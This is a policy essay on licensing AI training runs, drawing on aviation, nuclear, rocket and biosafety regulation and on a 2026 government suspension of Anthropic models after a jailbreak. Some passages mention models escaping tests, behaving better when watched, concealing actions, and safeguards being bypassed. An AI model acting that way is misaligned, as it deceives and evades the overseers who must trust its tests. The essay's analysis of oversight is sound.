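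Engineers calculate that figure from the failure rates of the parts and how the parts depend on one another. Nobody can confirm it by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A system that relies on only one sensor will get bad data once in 100,000 hours.

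The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Bad data from that sensor led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

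Boeing's employees had also done much of the FAA's work. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff approve parts of a design on its behalf because it can't employ enough specialists to check everything. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed.

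Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It kept delegation, which had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. Delegation is riskier for AI because the government has fewer engineers who could notice a mistake, and so less protection against capture. Late changes like the one to the software are also a risk for AI, so a developer that trains a model further after its safety test should have to tell the regulator and, in some cases, repeat the test.

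American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The government sets safety standards, buys some cars to test after they have gone on sale, and can order a recall. European governments, by contrast, must approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. Defenders of AI testing sometimes group cars with more strictly regulated products. Sexton, for example, writes that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, which is wrong about cars. The American system for cars resembles SB 53, California's disclosure law, except that carmakers must meet the government's standards rather than their own. That system works fairly well because a defective car usually hurts only a few people at a time, and the manufacturer can repair the other cars with the same defect.

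### Building a reactor and running it

A company that wants to build a nuclear power station in the United States has traditionally needed two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To start construction, it must show that the site and preliminary design are acceptable, and to start operation, that the finished plant, its staff and its emergency plans are safe. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single combined licence, but it must still show, before loading fuel, that it has built what it promised. The licences are meant chiefly to protect people who live nearby, most of whom have no say in whether the plant is built. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

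*Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's proposal for approving frontier models, has a similar pair of decisions. A dispute over a nuclear reactor shows what can go wrong between the first decision and the second. In 1956 the government allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its own expert committee doubted that anyone knew enough to call the design safe. A trade union sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the government because the company would still have to prove the reactor's safety before running it. Two justices dissented, partly because they expected officials to find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent millions. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though the containment held and nobody was hurt.

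A $1 billion training run would put the same pressure on whoever had to approve the finished model. Timing the approval is also harder for AI. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, so the second decision comes before the real danger. But a model acquires its abilities during training, and developers often let it use a computer well before training ends, so a decision about release could come after the danger has begun. The equivalent of permission to load fuel should therefore come partway through training, before the model starts using tools.

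The early history of reactors also shows that regulators can license a technology without a reliable figure for its risk, which some critics say AI licensing would require. Officials licensed civilian reactors for nearly two decades before the first full attempt to calculate the chance of a serious accident appeared in 1975. Until then they relied on precautions that made sense whatever the exact probability, such as strong containment buildings, backup cooling and sites away from cities.

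The commission's working target is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and at least five cores had melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 3,000 years. The comparison is rough because the reactors had different designs and regulators, but it gives some idea of how far practice can fall short of a target.

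### A numerical limit for rocket launches

American law protects people near a rocket launch much more than the passengers on board. A company needs an FAA licence to launch, and to get one it must show that the danger to the public is below fixed limits. For passengers, the company must disclose the risks in writing, tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and get their written consent. Congress has largely barred the FAA until 2028 from making rules for passengers' safety. Flanigan's argument works for these passengers, but not for people living under the flight path.

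The FAA adds up the danger to the public as an expected number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries:

E = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃ + ...

Each p is the chance of a particular kind of failure, and each n is the average number of casualties it would cause. Under rules adopted in 2020, E for a launch may not exceed 1 in 10,000, and no member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits are looser for people working nearby at the launch site. In August 2025 President Trump ordered a review of these rules aimed at loosening or repealing some of them.

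A low probability of disaster does not always satisfy the rules for rocket launches. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking up over a thinly populated area, where the debris would cause 0.004 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.00008, which is within the limit. But a separate provision covers failures with serious consequences. If a failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, as this one would, the operator must either have a way to destroy the rocket in flight or show that the rocket is reliable enough to do without one.

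If the accident in the sample run would kill 100,000 Americans, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it means ten expected deaths, which is 100,000 times the limit on expected casualties for a launch. The run would still easily meet the limit on individual risk, because each American's risk would be only 1 in 34 million. To meet the casualty limit, the developer would have to reduce the chance of an accident to one in a billion.

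The FRONTIER Act has no cap of this kind, so a model's benefits can outweigh any amount of risk. A cap would prevent that, but it works for rockets because engineers can estimate the risk from how debris falls and where people live. For a new rocket, the operator must also take account of how other new rockets built in similar circumstances have performed, and many of those have failed. There is no comparable record of training runs that ended in catastrophe.

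The requirement that a rocket operator be able to stop a flight is easier to apply to AI, but the system for doing so has to work. When SpaceX's Starship first flew, in April 2023, it went out of control and broke up about 40 seconds after the command to destroy it. A developer that promises to shut down a misbehaving model should have to demonstrate, before training begins, that it can do so quickly.

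### Experiments on genes and germs

Biologists were among the first scientists to stop their own experiments for fear that dangerous organisms might escape. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California followed in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required more secure laboratories for those that seemed riskier. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

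At that point nobody could say how dangerous the experiments were. Researchers then tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed many of its rules over the following years as such evidence accumulated. An AI regulator could likewise start with strict containment and ease it when experiments showed that a particular fear was unfounded. It would need to interpret the results more cautiously, because an AI model, unlike bacteria, may behave better when it is being tested.

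Rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous have been less stable. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The United States paused funding for some such experiments in 2014. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing each experiment's benefits and containment before deciding whether to fund it. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

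The public has good reason to want a say before dangerous research begins. In 2004 a researcher caught SARS at a laboratory in Beijing and infected her mother, who had never agreed to the risk and died. A training run is more like research on dangerous viruses than like making a drug, because the hazard appears in the laboratory and a copy can escape and may spread.

However, most of these controls depend on public funding. The NIH guidelines bound institutions that received NIH grants, and private companies followed them largely by choice. Frontier developers don't need government grants, so a condition on funding would not bind them.

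A better precedent is the federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Any laboratory that keeps them must register, whoever funds its work. For a few types of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, the laboratory must get approval first, and it may not keep the products of an unapproved experiment. An AI law could similarly require a developer that had trained a model illegally to destroy the weights. But AI researchers can't yet list the training methods that would make a model dangerous, the way biologists can list the pathogens and changes that worry them.

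### Particle colliders and flawed safety arguments

Some people have worried that particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. No outside regulator had to rule on these fears before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began operating. The laboratories asked physicists to review the danger, accepted their conclusion that it was negligible, and published the arguments.

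Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what such a conclusion is worth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it is really giving the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. To get the actual chance, a reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. The report estimates P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

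Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If a report puts the chance of an accident at 10%, the same allowance for error changes the answer by only about one part in 1,000.

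Serious flaws in scientific work aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. American physicists made a modelling mistake when they tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, even though they were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high. They expected at most eight megatons but got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

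The safety argument for the RHIC had a flaw too. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without any visible disaster. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived by luck. They repaired the argument with evidence about when the Earth formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The collider turned out to be even safer than the original analysis had shown, but it had already been running for five years when the flaw was corrected.

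Physicists strengthened the safety case for the LHC by making three arguments, all of which would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. They first gave reasons to think that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they argued, a stable black hole would probably carry an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth and destroyed it. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that any black hole the collider could make would grow too slowly to matter.

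Ord and colleagues still wanted more review before the machine started. They supposed for illustration that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from it. With 6.5 billion people alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had properly justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the safety case mentioned odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, but those odds settle very little because they assume the safety case is sound.

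One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for this to happen, and that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. Their answer also limits what the formula can be used to show about colliders. A mistake in the safety argument doesn't make a collider produce a black hole, and someone who thinks the feared physics is far-fetched can reasonably put the chance of disaster very low even if the argument is mistaken.

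That way out is harder to take for AI, because models have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. Suppose a developer's safety argument puts the chance of an accident in a training run at one in a million, but outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident if it is. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, the figure in the sample run. METR found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so a 10% chance of error is not a harsh assumption.

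A second argument would help if it could fail only for different reasons. With two independent arguments, each 10% likely to be flawed and each enough on its own, if sound, to put the risk at one in a million, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 91,000. A developer might argue both that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that it couldn't get out of its test environment, which are fairly independent claims. Good results on two similar behavioural tests aren't independent in this way, because the same flaw could undermine both.

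Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to show that an experiment is safe while another tries to show that it is dangerous, with each criticising the other. The history of the RHIC is a good reason to publish the result too, since outsiders found the flaw. Outside researchers can't look for flaws in the evidence that Anthropic withheld from its public risk report.

### What carries over to training

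The table compares the regimes as they stood when each applied to a new product or project.

| Technology | What the applicant must show | Who judges | Before what act | Whom the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A sound trial plan, then evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | First human dose, then sale | Trial subjects and patients |
| Airliners | A design that meets safety standards | FAA, partly through the maker's staff | Carrying passengers | Passengers and crew |
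| American cars | Compliance with federal standards | The carmaker | Sale | Drivers, passengers and others on the road |
| Reactors | A safe site and design, then a safe finished plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Construction, then loading fuel | People living nearby |
| Rocket launches | Public risk below numerical limits | FAA | Launch | People outside the project |
| Dangerous pathogens | Good containment and, for some funded work, sufficient benefits | Funders, or federal officials for listed germs | The experiment | Laboratory workers and the public |
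| Colliders | No credible route to disaster | The laboratory | Operation | Everyone |

The practice of requiring permission before a dangerous activity applies easily to AI training. Governments regulate rocket launches and laboratory work on germs before an accident happens, and this is widely accepted. These activities are also a better model than product testing for deciding whom to protect, because the people at risk haven't bought anything. They suggest useful conditions for a training licence, such as secure premises, a tested means of shutting down, and a further decision before the model first uses tools.

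Frontier AI lacks the body of knowledge that lets inspectors of other technologies tell a safe design from a dangerous one. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke. The standard required them to withstand 150% of the greatest load expected in service, and they broke at 154%. Engineers could come that close because they had a theory of how metal fails and had checked it against a great many broken parts. AI researchers can forecast some of a model's test scores, but neither developers nor regulators yet have a tested theory for predicting, from a training plan, how the model will fail.

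Copying the rules of a mature regime without that knowledge could produce a ban or a formality. Under the rocket limit, for example, a developer would have to show that the chance of an accident killing 100,000 people was below one in a billion. If the developer's safety argument had even a 1% chance of being flawed, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in that case, the overall risk would be at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. The regulator would have to either refuse every application or accept risk estimates that nobody believed.

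The lack of a theory isn't a reason to do nothing either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings about launching. It argues that regulators often have to rely on experts' rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but they did have a specific fear about a specific part. An expert who can point to something similar in a training run, such as a checkpoint that has begun to conceal its actions, gives a regulator a much better reason to stop the run than one with only a general worry about powerful models.

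Today's AI regulators have more in common with the regulators of the first nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA experiments than with the modern FDA or FAA. The early regulators required containment because they didn't know how likely harm was, and they changed the rules as they learned. The same approach to AI would set the strictest requirements for things engineers already understand, such as network isolation and protection against theft, and would require tests of the model mainly to build knowledge.

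Much of what we know about aviation safety came from investigating crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, independent of the FAA, investigates every American airline crash, can demand a company's records, and publishes its findings. A permanent AI investigator with the same powers could have examined the earlier training incidents that METR's short visit to OpenAI did not cover.

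## Limits on the state's power to stop a training run

An official with the power to stop training can put a developer out of business, which is a more serious harm than the embarrassment an accident investigator can cause. Accepting that the state may require tests therefore doesn't settle what it may do with the results. Courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe answer such questions with the proportionality test, which they use to review laws that restrict people's rights.

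### The proportionality test

A court using the test first asks whether the law has a legitimate aim. It then considers suitability (whether the law helps to achieve the aim) and necessity (whether no less restrictive measure would achieve it equally well). Finally, it considers balance, or whether the gain is worth the burden on those whose freedom the law restricts. A law that fails any step fails the test.

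In 1958 West Germany's Constitutional Court applied an early version of the proportionality test to the case of a pharmacist whom Bavaria had refused to let open a shop because the area already had enough pharmacies. The court said that the state could require qualifications, which an applicant can work to obtain, but that to keep out qualified people the state had to show that a grave danger to the public was proven or highly probable. By this reasoning, a safety test that any careful developer can pass would be easier to justify than a cap on the number of training runs.

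American judges have no single proportionality test. They uphold ordinary business regulation if it has any rational basis, and scrutinize it more closely only when it affects a fundamental right such as free speech. Proportionality in the United States is therefore mainly a standard for legislators to apply to their own work.

Preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim for any of the measures legislators have considered. Protecting established companies from competitors is not.

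Disclosure easily passes the remaining steps, because it requires little of a developer beyond the tests themselves and lets outsiders find mistakes. But requiring a company to publish weak points in its security would go too far, because that would help thieves. The company should report those confidentially. Audits are more intrusive, since outsiders see the company's secrets, and they are necessary only if published reports can't serve the same purpose. METR's experience suggests they can't, because METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples the company had withheld from its public risk report.

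A release gate is suitable for preventing misuse by customers but comes too late to prevent theft or escape during training. A developer is therefore right that a less burdensome release gate makes a training gate unnecessary, but only for preventing misuse. Whether a training gate is suitable is harder to settle and depends on what the gate involves. Checking that test systems are cut off from the internet plainly reduces the danger. Refusing permission because of a forecast of the model's capabilities may hardly reduce it, since forecasts are so poor at telling dangerous runs from safe ones.

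The sample run shows how a necessity test differs from a balancing test. Stopping only the runs that fail two independent tests is less restrictive than stopping every run that fails one, but it catches fewer dangerous runs, so a court couldn't reject the stricter rule as unnecessary. The court could still reject that rule when weighing gains against burdens, because only the less restrictive rule's gains justify its burden.

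On the sample run's figures, a moratorium is worth its cost only if the chance of an accident is above 1 in 500, or above 1 in 250 if half the danger would reappear in another country. People who fear extinction put the possible loss far above $1 trillion, so they will think a moratorium proportionate at much lower odds. But under a moratorium even the most careful developer can't qualify to train, and present evidence doesn't show that disaster is highly probable, which is the standard the German court set. That court was considering the danger of too many pharmacies, though, and it is reasonable to require less certainty when the harm would be irreversible. A moratorium should at least have an end date and a stated condition for lifting it early.

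### The order of June 12, 2026

The federal government has already switched off a frontier model, though after its release, not during training. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

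An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the licence requirement the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

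In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that recalling models over this kind of jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute.

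The government's account differs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, although Anthropic said officials never raised this with the company. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it, and said the law didn't require them to.

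The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

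Keeping a cyberweapon from foreign attackers is a legitimate aim. But if weaker public models could do everything the jailbreak made Fable do, withdrawing Fable achieved little. The order also took a useful tool away from people defending computer networks, as the think tank CEPA points out. Whether the order was necessary is harder to judge. The eventual fix was a filter against one technique, and the government has published nothing to show that every customer had to lose access while Anthropic built it. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, officials did try something milder first. But they could still have ordered Anthropic to fix it within a few days before imposing a ban that they must have known would be hard to confine to foreigners.

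### Standards, equal treatment, reasons and appeal

Officials told Axios that they left other companies' models alone because none was as capable as Mythos. That could be a fair reason for treating Anthropic differently. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's tests, which compared what the jailbreak had extracted from Fable, while the officials compared what the underlying models could do. But the government had published no capability limit, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had applied one consistently. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about all frontier models, including other companies'.

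Six days after the order, two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick asking what the factual basis for the order was, whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Publishing the standard beforehand would have answered much of what they asked. The White House could have supplied one for the future by publishing its August framework.

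The legal reasons were weak too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Answering a foreigner's question also probably does not export the model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to this kind of remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

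No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. A suit by Anthropic would also have been difficult, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic got its model back by negotiating with the officials who had taken it away, and promised them earlier access to future models.

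### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a more explicit power to address an imminent catastrophic risk through emergency orders, during training as well as after it. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). For example, an order could let a training run continue but prohibit giving the model internet access.

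The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days and would be entitled to a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

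To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings of fact and the main reasons for the order. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the imminent risk had passed.

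These limits are a great improvement on the June letter, and the deadlines matter particularly for training. Suppose the sample run's $1 billion pays for 100 days of computing, and the chips stand idle while an order is in force. A 45-day halt would cost $450 million. After one failed test, the expected loss from an accident is $1.6 billion, so the halt would pay for itself if inspectors used it to remove about 28% of the danger. A further 90 days under a final order would raise the cost to $1.35 billion, and inspectors would have to remove about 84%. If officials kept renewing the suspension, its cost would exceed the entire expected loss after 160 days, and the bill sets no maximum number of renewals.

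The bill's weakest point is the limited role it gives the courts. With one exception, no court could block or review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June ban lasted only 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge could review it. The Secretary would also choose who conducts the hearing. Once a developer reached court, the judge could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as finding it arbitrary or unlawful. The suspension would continue during the case unless the judge decided otherwise.

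The bill also defines the risk loosely. It sets no minimum probability for an "imminent" risk, so a Secretary could try to stop a run with a 0.16% chance of disaster or let one with a 10% chance continue. Before making a final order, the Secretary must apply the department's published assessment methods, but only if there are any. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

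### Safeguards that Anthropic and others propose

One option in Anthropic's June framework would require the agency to sue before imposing a fine or a ban. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary restriction could start immediately, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is better than the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, under which a developer has to wait for permission to go to court, because officials would have to go to a judge to keep the restriction. Another option would hold all equally capable models to the same standard and forbid the agency to favour or punish a company for unrelated reasons.

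Anthropic benefits from rules that would have hampered the June order, but any developer that fell out with an administration would too. The drawback is that one option in its framework would prevent the agency from acting on its own estimate of the risk. If intelligence officers learned that spies were about to steal a model during training, the agency shouldn't have to wait for an evaluator to agree. An exception for theft or an escape in progress would cover this without letting officials act on speculation about what a future model might do.

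*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require a software fix and monitoring, a moderate danger might lead to limits on who can use the model, and only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision, and its order would lapse if the agency missed either deadline. Critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in three days. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking a specific claim about a model it had already tested.

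That answer works less well for a model still in training, because the model will have changed since its last test. Officials can still take smaller steps first. They could cut off the model's access to tools, require better security or pause the run at its latest checkpoint, and order the developer to destroy the weights only if these steps were not enough.

### Whether training is speech

A developer could also argue that stopping a training run violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein gives this argument some support. In the 1990s, Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program because the law classed it as a munition. A federal court ruled that source code, the version people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but left open whether object code, the version a machine runs, is too.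 The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That seems right, since the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what the developer thinks. Developers could better argue that they choose what a model will say, much as an editor does, and that training carries out those choices. Even then, judges distinguish what code expresses from what it does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still barred a website from posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

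If training counted as speech, requiring approval before training would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. To stop a newspaper from printing something, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply that standard to a law that made AI research secret. They expect courts to be more lenient towards a law requiring approval of models, treating it as a licensing scheme with proper procedures.

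The Supreme Court set out those procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove its case there. Anthropic's court-enforcement option comes close to meeting these requirements. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders don't, because a suspension could last 45 days before any judge reviewed it and the developer would have to bring the case. If courts treated training as speech, they could well strike down that part of the bill.

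Courts would probably uphold a rule that required secure premises and isolated test systems before training, since those conditions apply regardless of the model's output. They are less certain to uphold a rule against training models that can explain how to make a nerve agent. A developer would say that the rule restricts speech because of its content, while the government would say that it restricts a dangerous tool. A rule against models that produce criticism of the president would almost certainly fail.

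Disclosure rules can also raise free speech problems. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because the court found that it probably forced them to speak about contested subjects. A rule that makes a company report a model's test scores is easier to defend than one that makes it publish its opinion of the model's dangers, which could face a similar challenge.

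Apart from free speech, a restriction also raises the question of who authorised it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Legion relied on the doctrine in its suit, and Rasser notes that it was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down the president's emergency tariffs. Officials would therefore struggle to base a federal training gate on export law, so it would need its own statute.

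### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to limit this power in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar text, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have introduced their own versions.

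Montana's wording turns two steps of the proportionality test into law and puts the burden on the state. A rule requiring developers to keep their test systems off the internet could meet this standard, since it is narrow and deals with something that has already gone wrong. A state ban on all training above 10^26 operations would be much harder to justify, because it would stop safe projects along with dangerous ones.

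Montana's statute can't override a federal one, so it wouldn't protect a data centre there from the FRONTIER Act. A later legislature could also repeal it, or make unlicensed training unlawful so that it no longer counted as computing for a lawful purpose. New Hampshire's version, a proposed amendment to the state constitution, would be harder to undo, but this would also make it harder for the state to respond if new evidence showed that the danger had grown.

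### Control over training as control over opponents

Mill feared that officials would abuse the power to prevent harm, and they had an obvious motive to do so when the June order was issued. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused terms allowing any lawful use of its models, because it feared they would be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it showed that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, and no public evidence proves one, but the government gave no detailed reasons for the order, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

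The power to stop a training run gives officials influence over developers even if they never use it. One person familiar with the June dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." A developer that needs permission every few months for a $1 billion project may stay quiet about a policy it opposes, or train its next model to be more polite about the president. The government already takes an interest in models' political output. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. A developer whose model falls short of that standard could lose a federal contract, which is much less serious than being refused permission to train.

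The courts offer some protection. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the National Rifle Association that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce companies into suppressing speech. But the developer would have to prove the officials' intent, which is difficult if they can cite a secret national security assessment.

A training gate is in one way more open to this abuse than a release gate, because officials can refuse a run before the public knows it was planned, and nobody can point to a finished model and show that it was harmless. On the other hand, a model that doesn't exist yet hasn't produced any output that could offend them. Officials have few excuses for punishing a company's politics if the law lets them consider only security, containment and the means of shutting down. They have many more if they can also consider whether the model will be beneficial,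 or aligned with the nation's values.

The danger would remain even if Congress passed no law. The June order came from an administration that opposed licensing, and it relied on a power Congress had written for other purposes. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto over releases in practice. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent the use of other powers by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a Secretary could avoid the Act's hearing, deadlines and written findings by calling the danger a matter of exports or military intelligence. Congress could prevent this by applying the same limits to any federal order that suspends a frontier model, whatever reason the official gives.
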